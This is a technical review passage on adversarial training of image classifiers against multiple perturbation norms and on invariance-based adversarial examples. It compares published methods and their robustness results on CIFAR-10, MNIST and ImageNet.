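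They then relied only on patterns that would survive any rescaling of the sizes. In one such pattern, training against elastic changes of size 4 or more generally raised accuracy against elastic changes of those sizes but lowered it against all four other types. Accuracy fell across the whole range of sizes for the other attacks, so a poor choice of size cannot explain the loss. Elastic training also generally gave lower accuracy against the other types than against elastic changes.

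Networks trained against ℓ2 attacks were slightly less accurate under ℓ∞ attacks than networks trained against ℓ∞, but more accurate under the four other types. Against the stronger half of all the attacks, training with the largest of the ℓ2 sizes compared did about as well as or better than ℓ∞ training, even with the best ℓ∞ size for each attack. The elastic result was the reverse, with a gain against one type and losses against four, so robustness does not seem to move between types at a fixed rate.

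Neither pattern shows that the loss is unavoidable. All the networks had the same design and trained on one attack at a time, and the researchers were not confident that their elastic attack always found the worst change.

### A matrix of gains and losses

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, measured the gains and losses directly. They started with a CIFAR-10 network that others had already hardened against ℓ∞ attacks. They trained it briefly, for three passes through the data, against one perturbation type after another, and recorded how each round changed its robust accuracy against 11 types. The types included the three norms, snow, fog, blur and artificial patterns such as wood grain and Gabor noise, which consists of small patches of stripes. These are some of the changes, in percentage points:

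| Trained against | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Sum over all 11 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | +5.8 | +7.7 | +4.1 | +30.3 |
| ℓ2 | −10.5 | +4.1 | +14.2 | +19.8 |
| ℓ1 | +3.7 | +8.5 | +19.2 | +57.9 |
| Wood grain | −21.2 | −29.8 | −30.1 | −118.9 |
| Gabor noise | +26.1 | +21.0 | +14.3 | +71.1 |

The sum of these robust accuracies is not conserved, although other totals could be. If training only moved robustness from one type to another, every row would add up to zero. The row totals in the table range from −118.9 to +71.1, and all 121 entries of the full matrix add up to about −158, an average loss of 1.3 points per entry. Wang and colleagues report a total of −35.5 for a smaller version with seven types.

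The matrix is also not symmetric. Training against ℓ∞ raised ℓ2 robustness, but training against ℓ2 lowered ℓ∞ robustness by 10.5 points. The starting point may explain this, because a network already hardened against ℓ∞ has a lot of ℓ∞ robustness to lose. It may also help explain the large gains from Gabor noise, because each round appears to have started from the network produced by the previous round. By the end of the wood-grain round, ℓ∞ robustness had fallen by a net 22 points from its original level, so the later gain of 26 points could be largely a recovery.

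Some entries may reflect unstable training more than any conflict between perturbation types. Training against pixel, one of the artificial changes, even made the network less robust to pixel itself. Wang and colleagues suggest that three passes were too few for training to stabilize. They also adjusted the strength of the non-norm attacks in their main experiments so that most left the original CIFAR-10 network with robust accuracy between 20% and 60%. This prevents scores from starting at zero, but it makes the attacks comparable only for a network trained against ℓ∞.

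Their mathematical account of the losses concerns the size of the training steps. Let R be the average of the losses under two attacks, and let a round of training against one of them move the network's weights by Δθ. For small steps, the change in R is at most about

$$-\|\nabla R\|\,\|\Delta\theta\|\cos\psi + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\,\|\Delta\theta\|^2$$

where ψ is the angle between the gradient of R and the gradient of the loss under the attack used for training, and λ measures how sharply R can curve upwards. If the gradient of R has length 1, cos ψ is 0.5 and λ is 10, a step of length 0.05 lowers the average loss by at least about 0.01. A step of length 0.2 can raise it by 0.1. The same two attacks can therefore help or harm each other on average, depending on how far the weights move. If the angle is more than 90 degrees, however, even a very small step raises the average loss.

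At least part of the harm in the matrix therefore looks like a side effect of training on one perturbation type for too long. But the formula only covers weights near the current ones, so it cannot show whether a different network would resist every type well.

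## Training against several perturbation types at once, since 2019

Training against one perturbation type can make a network less robust to others, so an obvious remedy is to train against several at once. This also tests the waterbed idea. If one network could match the robustness of networks trained against each type alone, then those networks' weakness to other attacks would be a side effect of narrow training.

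The usual measure is union accuracy. It depends on which pictures each attack succeeds on, as well as how many. Suppose an ℓ∞ attack and an ℓ1 attack each fool a network on half of the test pictures. Union accuracy is 50% if both attacks succeed on the same half, and zero if the two halves don't overlap.

### The cost of a training step

Tramèr and Boneh proposed two methods in 2019. In each training step, both run three attacks on each picture, one within each norm's ball. The average method, AVG, trains on all three altered pictures to reduce the sum of their losses. The worst-case method, MAX, trains only on the altered picture with the highest loss. MAX directly optimizes for union accuracy, while with AVG, smaller losses under two norms can offset a large loss under the third. Both methods take about three times as much computation as training against one norm.

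Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, merged the three attacks into one, multi steepest descent (MSD). Each attack step computes one gradient and turns it into three candidate moves. For two colour values with a gradient of (4, 3) and a step size of α, the ℓ∞ move is (α, α), the ℓ2 move is (0.8α, 0.6α) and the ℓ1 move is (α, 0). In practice the ℓ1 move changes several values at once, because changing one at a time takes too long. The algorithm projects each candidate onto its own ball, measures the loss at all three and continues from the one with the highest loss. The attack can therefore switch norms between steps and find changes that three separate attacks miss. Because each step needs three evaluations of the network, MSD takes about twice as much computation as single-norm training.

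On CIFAR-10, with radii of 0.03 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1, Maini and colleagues reported a union accuracy of 47.0% for MSD, 40.6% for AVG and 34.9% for MAX. On MNIST, the figures were 58.4% for MSD, 34.9% for AVG and 42.1% for MAX. The older methods, AVG and MAX, were hard to tune. On MNIST, only a tenth of the MAX settings they tried gave a union accuracy above 40%, while about 40% of the MSD runs exceeded 50%. Many of the weaker networks resisted gradient attacks but not gradient-free ones, and their first layers had learned the same kind of thresholds Tramèr and Boneh found. Some of the apparent conflict between norms in 2019 therefore came from poor optimisation.

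The 47.0% figure was probably too high. Scionis and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network that Maini and colleagues had trained on all three norms, and measured 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The network's union accuracy at that radius cannot exceed 35.5%. The original paper reported 48.0% ℓ∞ accuracy at a radius of 0.03, which is only slightly smaller than 8/255.

A faster method, stochastic adversarial training (SAT), picks one norm at random for each batch of images and runs only that norm's attack. Croce and Hein timed the methods on a small CIFAR-10 network in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021). One pass through the data took 151 seconds for ℓ∞ training, 161 for SAT, 306 for MSD, 466 for MAX and 479 for AVG.

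### Why two norms can protect against a third

Croce and Hein also proposed extreme-norm adversarial training (E-AT), which leaves out the ℓ2 attack. It runs either an ℓ1 or an ℓ∞ attack on each batch, so it takes about as much compute as SAT.

The reasoning is exact for a linear classifier with weights w. Suppose its score on some picture is m, and it withstands both attacks, with radii ε₁ and ε∞. By the dual-norm rule given earlier, neither ε₁ times the largest absolute weight nor ε∞ times the sum of the absolute weights can then exceed m, so

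$$\|w\|_2^2=\sum_i w_i^2 \;\le\; \max_i|w_i|\,\sum_i|w_i| \;\le\; \frac{m}{\varepsilon_1}\cdot\frac{m}{\varepsilon_\infty}$$

An ℓ2 attack lowers the score by at most the attack's radius times ‖w‖₂, so no ℓ2 change smaller than √(ε₁ε∞) can flip the answer. In the earlier example with weights of 2 and 1, the ℓ1 margin was 2.50 and the ℓ∞ margin was 1.67. Together, these margins guarantee an ℓ2 margin of at least 2.04, and the actual ℓ2 margin was 2.24.

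The same result follows geometrically. A linear classifier has a flat boundary, so if it is right at two points, it is right everywhere on the line between them. The lines between points of the ℓ1 ball and points of the ℓ∞ ball fill the convex hull of the two balls, and the largest ℓ2 ball inside this hull has a radius of about √(ε₁ε∞). For ε₁ = 12 and ε∞ = 8/255, this radius is 0.61, more than the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The largest ℓ2 ball inside the union of the two balls has a radius of only 0.22.

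Neural networks are not linear, so Croce and Hein tested whether the result still holds approximately. They trained networks with several pairs of radii, from 6 in ℓ1 and 16/255 in ℓ∞ to 24 and 4/255. The largest ℓ2 ball inside the convex hull is nearly the same for every pair, while the largest one inside the union of the two balls grows from a radius of about 0.13 to 0.43. The networks had similar ℓ2 robustness for all the pairs, as expected from the convex hull. E-AT also reached 66.4% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks without training on them, compared with 66.0% for MAX and 65.9% for MSD, which both trained on ℓ2 attacks.

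Training against two norms is not enough if the ℓ2 radius is much larger than the hull allows. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared methods at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, with the other radii unchanged. E-AT's ℓ2 accuracy was 25.5%, compared with 35.7% for Tramèr and Boneh's method.

E-AT can also quickly make a network trained against one perturbation type robust to several. For each batch, it picks an attack with probability proportional to the network's recent error rate under that attack. If the error rate is 90% under ℓ1 and 50% under ℓ∞, it uses the ℓ1 attack for 64% of the batches. Croce and Hein started with a very large CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ attacks, which had 65.6% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and 8.1% under ℓ1. After three passes through the data, it had 54.3% under ℓ∞ and 58.3% under ℓ1, and its union accuracy had risen from 8.1% to 51.2%.

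### Keeping the robustness a network already has

That conversion lowered ℓ∞ accuracy by 11 points. In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) tried to reduce this kind of drop. They noticed that a single pass of ℓ1 training removes much of an ℓ∞ network's original robustness, and designed a loss function that discourages this.

A RAMP training step runs an ℓ∞ and an ℓ1 attack on every picture, which takes about twice the attack computation of single-norm training. The loss has two parts:

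$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\max} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{KL}$$

The first term is the loss on the worse of the two altered pictures, as in MAX. The second applies only to pictures that the network still classifies correctly under the ℓ∞ attack. It penalises differences between the class probabilities for the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 versions, which trains the network to treat the ℓ1 version like the ℓ∞ version it already classifies correctly. Jiang and Singh wrote that they chose ℓ1 and ℓ∞ because those balls have the largest volumes. But in 3,072 dimensions, the ℓ1 ball of radius 12 has the smallest volume of the three, so the convex hull is a better reason for the choice.

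When training from scratch, RAMP also uses ordinary training to protect clean accuracy. In each pass, two copies of the network start from the same weights, and one trains on unaltered images while the other trains on attacked ones. RAMP then compares how each layer's weights changed in the two copies and mixes the useful part of the ordinary update into the adversarial one.

In *Generalist++*, Wang and colleagues also train a separate copy of the network for each norm, each with its own training settings. They continually average the copies' weights into a global network and, later in training, periodically restart the copies from it so that they don't drift too far apart. With two norms, each step requires two attacks and updates to two networks, but the final network is no larger than usual. A wide CIFAR-10 network trained this way on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 reached 88.1% accuracy on clean images, 53.3%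 under ℓ∞ attacks and 68.1% under ℓ2 attacks. A network of the same design trained only on ℓ∞ did worse on all three measures, with 87.3%, 46.1% and 54.0% respectively.

The "union" accuracy of 60.7% in that paper is the average of the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 figures. By the usual definition, union accuracy can't exceed 53.3% here. The experiments also left out ℓ1, which conflicts most with ℓ∞. The baselines may have been poorly tuned, since a small network trained with E-AT had 72.7% clean accuracy in this comparison but 81.9% in Croce and Hein's own.

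Jin and colleagues improved RAMP by penalizing correlations between a network's weights. They estimated these correlations from the activity of the network's last layer. The penalty made each pass about 20% slower when they timed it in ordinary ℓ∞ training.

### Joint networks compared with specialists

All the networks in this table are ResNet-18s, a fairly small design, trained on CIFAR-10. The first seven rows come from Croce and Hein and the last four from Jin and colleagues. The last four use a different ℓ2 or ℓ∞ radius, so their union accuracies are not comparable with those in the first seven.

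| Radii (ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1) | Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255, 0.5, 12 | ℓ∞ only | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| 8/255, 0.5, 12 | ℓ2 only | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| 8/255, 0.5, 12 | ℓ1 only | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |
| 8/255, 0.5, 12 | AVG (2019) | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% |
| 8/255, 0.5, 12 | MAX (2019) | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
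| 8/255, 0.5, 12 | MSD (2019) | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% |
| 8/255, 0.5, 12 | E-AT (2021) | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| 8/255, 1.5, 12 | RAMP (2024) | 74.4% | 43.4% | 37.2% | 51.1% | 37.1% |
| 8/255, 1.5, 12 | RAMP with S2O (2026) | 74.9% | 43.4% | 37.6% | 52.6% | 37.5% |
| 2/255, 0.5, 12 | RAMP (2024) | 86.3% | 73.3% | 64.9% | 59.1% | 59.1% |
| 2/255, 0.5, 12 | RAMP with S2O (2026) | 87.1% | 73.6% | 65.3% | 59.9% | 59.9% |

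Joint training reduces robustness slightly in ℓ2 and more in ℓ1, while the loss in ℓ∞ depends on the method. MAX falls short of models trained against a single norm by 2.4 points in ℓ∞, 2.7 in ℓ2 and 10.9 in ℓ1. E-AT's losses are more even, at 5.1 points in ℓ∞, 2.3 in ℓ2 and 6.5 in ℓ1.

Union accuracy cannot exceed ℓ∞ accuracy, so the ℓ∞ specialist's 48.1% is a natural target. AVG falls 8.0 points short of it and MAX falls 4.1 points short. With the same design and radii, RAMP reached 81.2% clean accuracy and 44.6% union accuracy, 3.5 points below the target. RAMP therefore closed 4.5 points of AVG's gap, but MAX had already closed 3.9 of those points in 2019. For small networks, later methods have mainly reduced the computation needed for joint training.

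The table also shows that if a joint network withstands the hardest attack on a picture, it almost always withstands the other two. For AVG, MAX, MSD and E-AT, union accuracy is at most 1.7 points below accuracy under the hardest single attack, and in the last four rows the difference is at most 0.1. At these radii, improving union accuracy therefore mostly means improving accuracy under one norm, which is ℓ∞ in the first group, ℓ2 in the second and ℓ1 in the third.

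Larger networks reach higher union accuracy, but they lose more accuracy in their original norm when fine-tuned for several norms. Croce and Hein applied E-AT to five ℓ∞ specialists. The one that started at 50.9% ℓ∞ accuracy lost 4.9 points, and the one that started at 65.6% lost 11.3. The latter ended 3.5 points below the best ℓ2 specialist and 11.9 below the best ℓ1 specialist. RAMP later raised the best union accuracy from 51.2% to 53.3%, still 12 points below the ℓ∞ specialist's original ℓ∞ accuracy. These results come from very short fine-tuning. Croce and Hein found that more passes kept raising union accuracy, so longer fine-tuning might narrow the remaining gap.

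The starting point made little difference to the final compromise between norms. A second network of the same very large design began as an ℓ2 specialist, with 43.1% accuracy against ℓ∞ perturbations and 34.6% against ℓ1. After E-AT, these rose to 51.9% and 58.8%, close to the 54.3% and 58.3% of the network that began as an ℓ∞ specialist. Against ℓ2 perturbations, the two networks ended at 79.2% and 78.2%.

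The same pattern holds on ImageNet, where Croce and Hein used radii of 4/255 in ℓ∞, 2 in ℓ2 and 255 in ℓ1. One pass of E-AT lowered a vision transformer's ℓ∞ accuracy from 41.7% to 36.4% and its clean accuracy from 72.8% to 68.0%. It raised ℓ1 accuracy from 2.7% to 28.4% and union accuracy from 2.7% to 26.7%. Fine-tuning the same transformer only against ℓ1 perturbations gave an ℓ1 accuracy of 33.9%. RAMP's best union accuracy on ImageNet is 29.1%.

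### Proofs of robustness in several norms

All these figures are upper bounds on robustness. Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) instead trained networks whose robustness to both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations can be proved by computer (*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*).

Their method builds on interval bound propagation, which replaces a picture with a box, a lower and an upper limit for every colour value. The algorithm calculates the range of each internal value layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest for every other class, no change within the box can alter the answer. Large boxes give very loose ranges, so in training the algorithm first runs an attack and then propagates only a small box around the altered picture.

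A training step can combine the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms by taking a weighted sum of their losses, taking the larger loss, or using one norm for half of the batch and the other for the rest. Jiang and colleagues also added a penalty, similar to RAMP's, that applies to images already certified in one norm and pushes the bounds on their scores in the two norms closer together.

The conflict between norms looks much worse when robustness is certified than when it is tested with attacks. On CIFAR-10, with radii of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2, a network with certified ℓ∞ training had a certified ℓ2 accuracy of only 6.0%, and one with certified ℓ2 training had a certified ℓ∞ accuracy of 0%. Croce and Hein's network, trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, still classified 59.7% of pictures correctly under ℓ2 attacks. The networks and training methods differ, but some of the certified conflict may come from loose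 bounds, since a failed proof doesn't mean that an attack would succeed.

Jiang and colleagues found that joint training and fine-tuning substantially improved certified union accuracy. They report a figure of 25.8% for CIFAR-10, but do not make clear whether this is the accuracy they reached or the number of points they gained. The networks also had better certified accuracy under geometric changes and altered patches, which were not included in their training.

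### Attacks left out of training

Training on several norms also helps against unfamiliar attacks. Croce and Hein tested wide CIFAR-10 networks on eight attacks that none of the networks had trained on. One changed only a few pixels, one a patch and one the picture's frame. The other five were worst-case versions of fog, snow, Gabor noise, elastic distortion and JPEG compression.

| Training | Clean | Fog | Average of the eight | Union of the eight |
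|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 47.3% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ only | 81.9% | 36.0% | 30.5% | 2.0% |
| ℓ2 only | 87.8% | 44.9% | 29.6% | 4.5% |
| ℓ1 only | 83.5% | 35.6% | 34.9% | 8.6% |
| MAX | 80.1% | 34.5% | 39.7% | 15.3% |
| E-AT | 79.1% | 34.8% | 40.4% | 15.9% |

E-AT improved average accuracy by 28 points over ordinary training and nearly doubled the union accuracy of the best network trained against a single perturbation type. But it was 12.5 points less accurate than the ordinary network in fog, where earlier adversarially trained networks had also done poorly. Its lower clean accuracy could explain much of this loss, since it kept 44% of its correct answers under the fog attack, compared with 50% for the ordinary network.

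The failures also overlap much less here than they do across the three norms. E-AT scored at least 30.5% under each of the eight attacks, but only 15.9% under all of them together. RAMP's union accuracy of 26.1% can't be compared directly with E-AT's because it was measured on a different set of unfamiliar attacks.

For a fixed network, adding another attack type can only lower union accuracy or leave it unchanged, because each new attack is another chance to fail. The more interesting case is a network that also trains on the new types. Wang and colleagues, who produced their matrix of gains and losses by training on one type after another, also trained CIFAR-10 networks on a mixture of 21 types (the three norms and 18 others).

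Their algorithm treats the choice of attack as a multi-armed bandit problem. At each step it trains on a single attack, favouring those whose recent use has reduced the network's loss under that attack or others, with a bonus for attacks it has seldom tried. Starting from a network trained for ℓ∞ robustness, the method raised average accuracy under attack from 31.1% to 52.9% across the three norms and from 35.9% to 50.7% across the other types. Clean accuracy rose from 82.9% to 85.3%. Training on a mixture therefore avoided the overall declines in accuracy that came from training on one type at a time.

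The new algorithm's way of choosing attacks contributed little to this result. With equal weight on the norms and the other types, random choice averaged 51.4% and the new algorithm 51.8%, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. Running all 21 attacks at every step gave 51.5% and took about 13 hours, compared with 40 minutes for the new algorithm.

Wang and colleagues also added the 18 other types a few at a time. Average accuracy over all types rose steadily, while average accuracy under the three norms fell slightly, by less than the gain elsewhere. The researchers did not report union accuracy, which can fall even when averages rise.

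### How much of the loss is unavoidable

Much of the loss attributed to conflict between norms comes from how researchers train the networks. Scionis and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 trained only against ℓ2 perturbations. It was 44.0% accurate against ℓ∞, 77.1% against ℓ2 and 43.1% against ℓ1, compared with 35.5%, 58.9% and 40.3% for the network that Maini and colleagues trained on all three norms. A better training recipe for one norm therefore outweighed any benefit of training on three.

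Transfer between norms also varies greatly among networks with the same kind of training. Scionis and colleagues tested two ImageNet networks trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations. One was 51.3% accurate against ℓ∞ perturbations of radius 4/255, 31.3% against ℓ2 perturbations of radius 3, and 40.7% against ℓ1 perturbations of radius 40. The other was 29.5%, 1.0% and 1.7% accurate at the same radii. Robustness from ℓ∞ training therefore does not always transfer poorly to the other norms.

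The conflict between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 is the part of the loss that looks most like a limit. Among the five joint methods that Croce and Hein compared on small networks (the four in the table and SAT), those with higher ℓ∞ accuracy mostly had lower ℓ1 accuracy. The sum of the two accuracies ranged only from 92.9% to 96.0%, and no method came within 6 points of both specialists. Switching between these methods therefore mostly trades robustness in one norm for robustness in the other.

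But the total varies between networks. It was 54.4% for the small ℓ∞ specialist, 81.6% for the ℓ1 specialist, and 112.6% after E-AT for the very large network, which also had more training data. The narrow range for the small joint networks therefore suggests a limit that depends on network size and data.

The pictures themselves probably do not make this conflict unavoidable. In Tramèr and Boneh's theorem, an ℓ∞ change to one class and an ℓ1 change to the other produce identical examples. At the usual radii, this can happen to two CIFAR-10 pictures only if their colour values differ by a total of at most 12 + 96.4 = 108.4, an average of 9 levels out of 255. Pictures of different classes are presumably seldom that similar. Like Yang and colleagues' separation result, this suggests that a classifier could withstand both attacks on the pictures in the dataset, but not that training can find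 one that also works on new pictures.

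## Networks that ignore changes that matter, since 2019

All the attacks described so far try to change a network's answer without changing a picture's true label. A small change can also do the reverse, turning a handwritten 3 into a 5 while the network still answers "3". Researchers call the first kind of picture a sensitivity-based adversarial example and the second an invariance-based one. Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its answer everywhere inside a ball around each training picture, so it could reduce sensitivity-based errors while increasing invariance-based ones.

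In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) defined invariance-based examples and found them in networks without adversarial training. They built an invertible network, whose final values determine the input picture exactly. For ImageNet, 1,000 of these values are the class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest. They combined one picture's class scores with another picture's remaining values and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second one but had exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 classes.

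*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen et al., 2019) studied invariance-based examples, in which an input's true class changes but the network's prediction does not. It set no limit on the size of the change, which makes such examples easier to find. It attributed the problem to the usual training loss, which gives a network no reason to use further evidence about a class once it has enough to predict the label. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen et al., 2019) then reported that when changes were confined to an ℓp ball, hardened classifiers were more vulnerable to these examples than undefended ones.

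### Two digits in one ball

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 of the image's 784 pixels (*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, 2020). If a classifier gives the same answer for the 3 and for every image that differs from it in at most 20 pixels, it also gives that answer for the 5, so it must be wrong about one of the two digits.

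In general, suppose x and x′ lie within ε of each other but have different true labels. If a classifier f is constant on the ε-ball around x, then f(x′) = f(x), so f mislabels at least one of them. If f is constant on the ε-balls around both inputs, the same holds when x and x′ are up to 2ε apart, because the two balls share the point halfway between them. A radius of 10 pixels is therefore enough for the 3 and the 5, which differ by 20 pixel changes. The picture with 10 of those changes lies in both balls, so f must give the 3 and the 5 the same label.

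Among test pictures that have a neighbour of another class inside the ball, robust accuracy and accuracy on those neighbours add up to at most 100%. The sum is not conserved, because a poor classifier can fail at both. The limit applies only to classifiers that must give the same answer throughout each ball, so it does not prevent a person from telling the 3 from the 5 while ignoring harmless noise.

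A distance measure would avoid the conflict if it always placed pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes. But anyone with such a measure could classify every picture perfectly by comparing it with one example of each class, so finding the measure is as hard as solving the original task. The ℓ2 norm is far from this ideal. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple using a change of ℓ2 size 19, while random noise of the same size was imperceptible.

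### How people and networks labelled the altered digits

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, because no other image dataset had networks that resisted large changes. For each of 100 test digits, their algorithm rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training digits of other classes to find the one that differed from the test digit in the fewest pixels. It grouped the differing pixels into clusters, tried every combination of clusters, and used a generative model to pick the combination that looked most like a real digit. The median successful change altered 25 pixels. A second version moved every pixel's value towards that of a digit of another class by at most 0.3 or 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand.

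Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as a success if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label. The few-pixel changes succeeded on 55% of digits. At a radius of 0.3, the automated ℓ∞ changes succeeded on 21% and the handmade ones on 26%. At 0.4, the rates rose to 37% and 88%.

The next table covers only digits whose label changed for people. It gives the share on which each network agreed with the new label:

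| Network | Few-pixel changes | ℓ∞ 0.3 | ℓ∞ 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Trained against ℓ∞ changes of 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Trained against ℓ2 changes of 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS (based on generative models) | 47% | 0% | 8% |

Every hardened network did worse than the ordinary one on all three kinds of change. The samples are small, but the differences are large.

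Some of this loss follows from the argument about balls. The ℓ∞-trained network had 92% robust accuracy at a radius of 0.3, so it had to keep its original answer on nearly all digits altered that much. At 0.4 its robust accuracy was only 7%, so robustness no longer required it to ignore changes of that size. Yet it agreed with people on only 16% of those digits, compared with 51% for the ordinary network. When Tramèr and colleagues trained networks at a series of radii, larger radii led to less agreement with people, and even a network trained at 0.2 did worse than an ordinary one on changes of 0.3 or more. The loss that the argument doesn't explain looks like a side effect of adversarial training.

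The researchers also tested a network from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), which was proven to have at least 87% robust accuracy at a radius of 0.4. On the 100 automated examples at that radius, its answer matched the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits. A network that never changed its answer would agree with people about as often, because people changed their labels on 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the handmade ones. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the original label stays right for every change within the radius.

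### Features more robust than the label

A network can have high robust accuracy even at a radius large enough to change which digit people see, because the test set contains no such altered digits and robust accuracy counts the original label as correct. Tramèr and colleagues built a model of how this happens.

In their model, the true label is the sign of a feature x₁, which is ½ or −½. A second feature, x₂, is 1 or −1 and matches the label with probability (1 + 1/k)/2. In the wider world k is large. If k is 100, x₂ matches the label 50.5% of the time and is almost useless. But people who assemble datasets remove unusual examples, which makes accidental patterns more reliable. If k is 1.1 in the dataset, x₂ matches the label about 95% of the time.

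A classifier that uses only x₂ therefore has about 95% accuracy on the dataset. An ℓ∞ attacker with a radius of 0.99 cannot flip x₂, so the classifier's robust accuracy is also about 95%. But changing x₁ by just over ½ can flip both it and the true label, so an attacker can always make the classifier's output wrong. MNIST has similar features. For example, the number of pixels brighter than ½ helps identify 8s in the dataset and is robust to large changes, though it presumably helps little in identifying 8s in general.

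The model allows this fault but does not require it. A classifier that uses x₁ alone is wrong only where the dataset is mislabelled, and it resists every change smaller than ½. As Tramèr and colleagues define the data, it is also the most accurate classifier, because the many weak features add no information once x₁ is known. They state instead that the most accurate classifier also relies on those weak features and is therefore fragile.

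Based on the model, one possible remedy is to vary the features that should not matter. Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted digits during adversarial training, and the resulting networks' labels matched people's labels more often. At large radii, these networks still did worse than an undefended network.

### Whether a smaller radius solves the problem

One could object that the loss comes from a badly chosen threat model, in which the radius ε was too large. If ε is smaller than the distance at which any picture's meaning changes, all the pictures in a ball have the same true label, and the two digits can no longer conflict.

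This works against the most extreme results, but the standard radii are already too large for some pictures. On MNIST, the usual radius of 0.3 changed people's labels for about a fifth of the digits. In the CIFAR-10 study by Bartoldson and colleagues, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer on 39% of the 727 attacked pictures whose original class was no longer clear. Robust accuracy therefore counts the network as wrong on about 3% of the test set where its answer matches most people's. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) found that people could tell that over 80% of pictures altered at 8/255 had been altered, although noticing an alteration is different from seeing another class.

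No single radius fits every picture. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) shows examples of low-contrast pictures that change class at radii where high-contrast pictures keep theirs. A radius small enough for the low-contrast pictures gives the high-contrast ones less protection than they could have. Even for one picture, the safe distance depends on the direction of the change, as the goldfinch example shows.

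### A separate radius for each image

In *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) attributed the loss of clean accuracy to overlapping balls. They showed a CIFAR-10 bird whose 8/255 ball contains pictures that look like deer, and argued that a network that calls everything in this ball a bird will misclassify similar deer at test time. Yang and colleagues' measurements of class separation count against this explanation, since no CIFAR-10 test picture is within 8/255 of a training picture of another class. Any harm to clean accuracy would have to be indirect, for example through a distorted decision boundary elsewhere.

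Their method gives each training picture its own radius. After ten passes with a fixed radius, the algorithm attacks each picture at its current radius, a slightly larger one and a slightly smaller one. It then moves the picture's radius towards the largest of the three at which the network still answers correctly, or towards the smallest if the network fails at the other two. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18's clean accuracy rose from 83.2% to 87.3%, while its robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 42.4% to 41.2%. A wider network's clean accuracy rose from 86.9% to 91.3%, and its robust accuracy rose from 44.8% to 46.5%.

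On ImageNet, the effect depended on the size of the attack. Compared with a ResNet-50 trained at a fixed radius of 16/255, the ResNet-50 was 12 points more accurate on clean images and 11 points more accurate against attacks of 4/255, but 13 points less accurate against attacks of 16/255.

These tests used gradient attacks, and later tests with AutoAttack were less favourable to this kind of method. According to *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024), a related method called MMA did not improve on standard adversarial training under AutoAttack. *Robust Alignment* collected results for ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100 at 8/255:

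| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 56.6% | 25.0% |
| MMA (2020) | 60.6% | 18.4% |
| HAT (2022) | 59.2% | 23.8% |
| RAAT (2026) | 58.5% | 25.7% |

MMA and HAT, which both treat images near the decision boundary more gently, gained clean accuracy but lost robustness. RAAT, the method that *Robust Alignment* proposes, improved both slightly.

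RAAT was based on an experiment with CIFAR-10 pictures that a network classified correctly but could misclassify after a change of only 0.8/255. Using much weaker attacks on these pictures during training hardly affected the network's robustness, and at a suitable strength it raised clean accuracy. Weakening the attacks on all the other pictures greatly reduced robustness. One likely reason is that the network would fail on the fragile pictures at 8/255 anyway, so training on them with full-strength attacks helps little. Some of the lost clean accuracy is therefore a side effect of using one radius for every picture. But RAAT also adds a second term to the training loss, so the smaller radius does not account for all of its gain.

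All these methods set the radius based on where the network fails rather than where people would say a picture's meaning changes. Balaji and colleagues noted that the pictures with small radii often looked ambiguous, but the published comparisons do not test whether the networks' predictions change when a picture's meaning does.

### Training against both kinds of example

Addepalli and colleagues tried to treat changes that alter a picture's meaning differently from changes that don't. Simply doubling the training radius on CIFAR-10 from 8/255 to 16/255 cut a standard network's clean accuracy from 81.1% to 64.9%. At the larger radius, an attacked frog can look partly like a deer, but the training label is still "frog".

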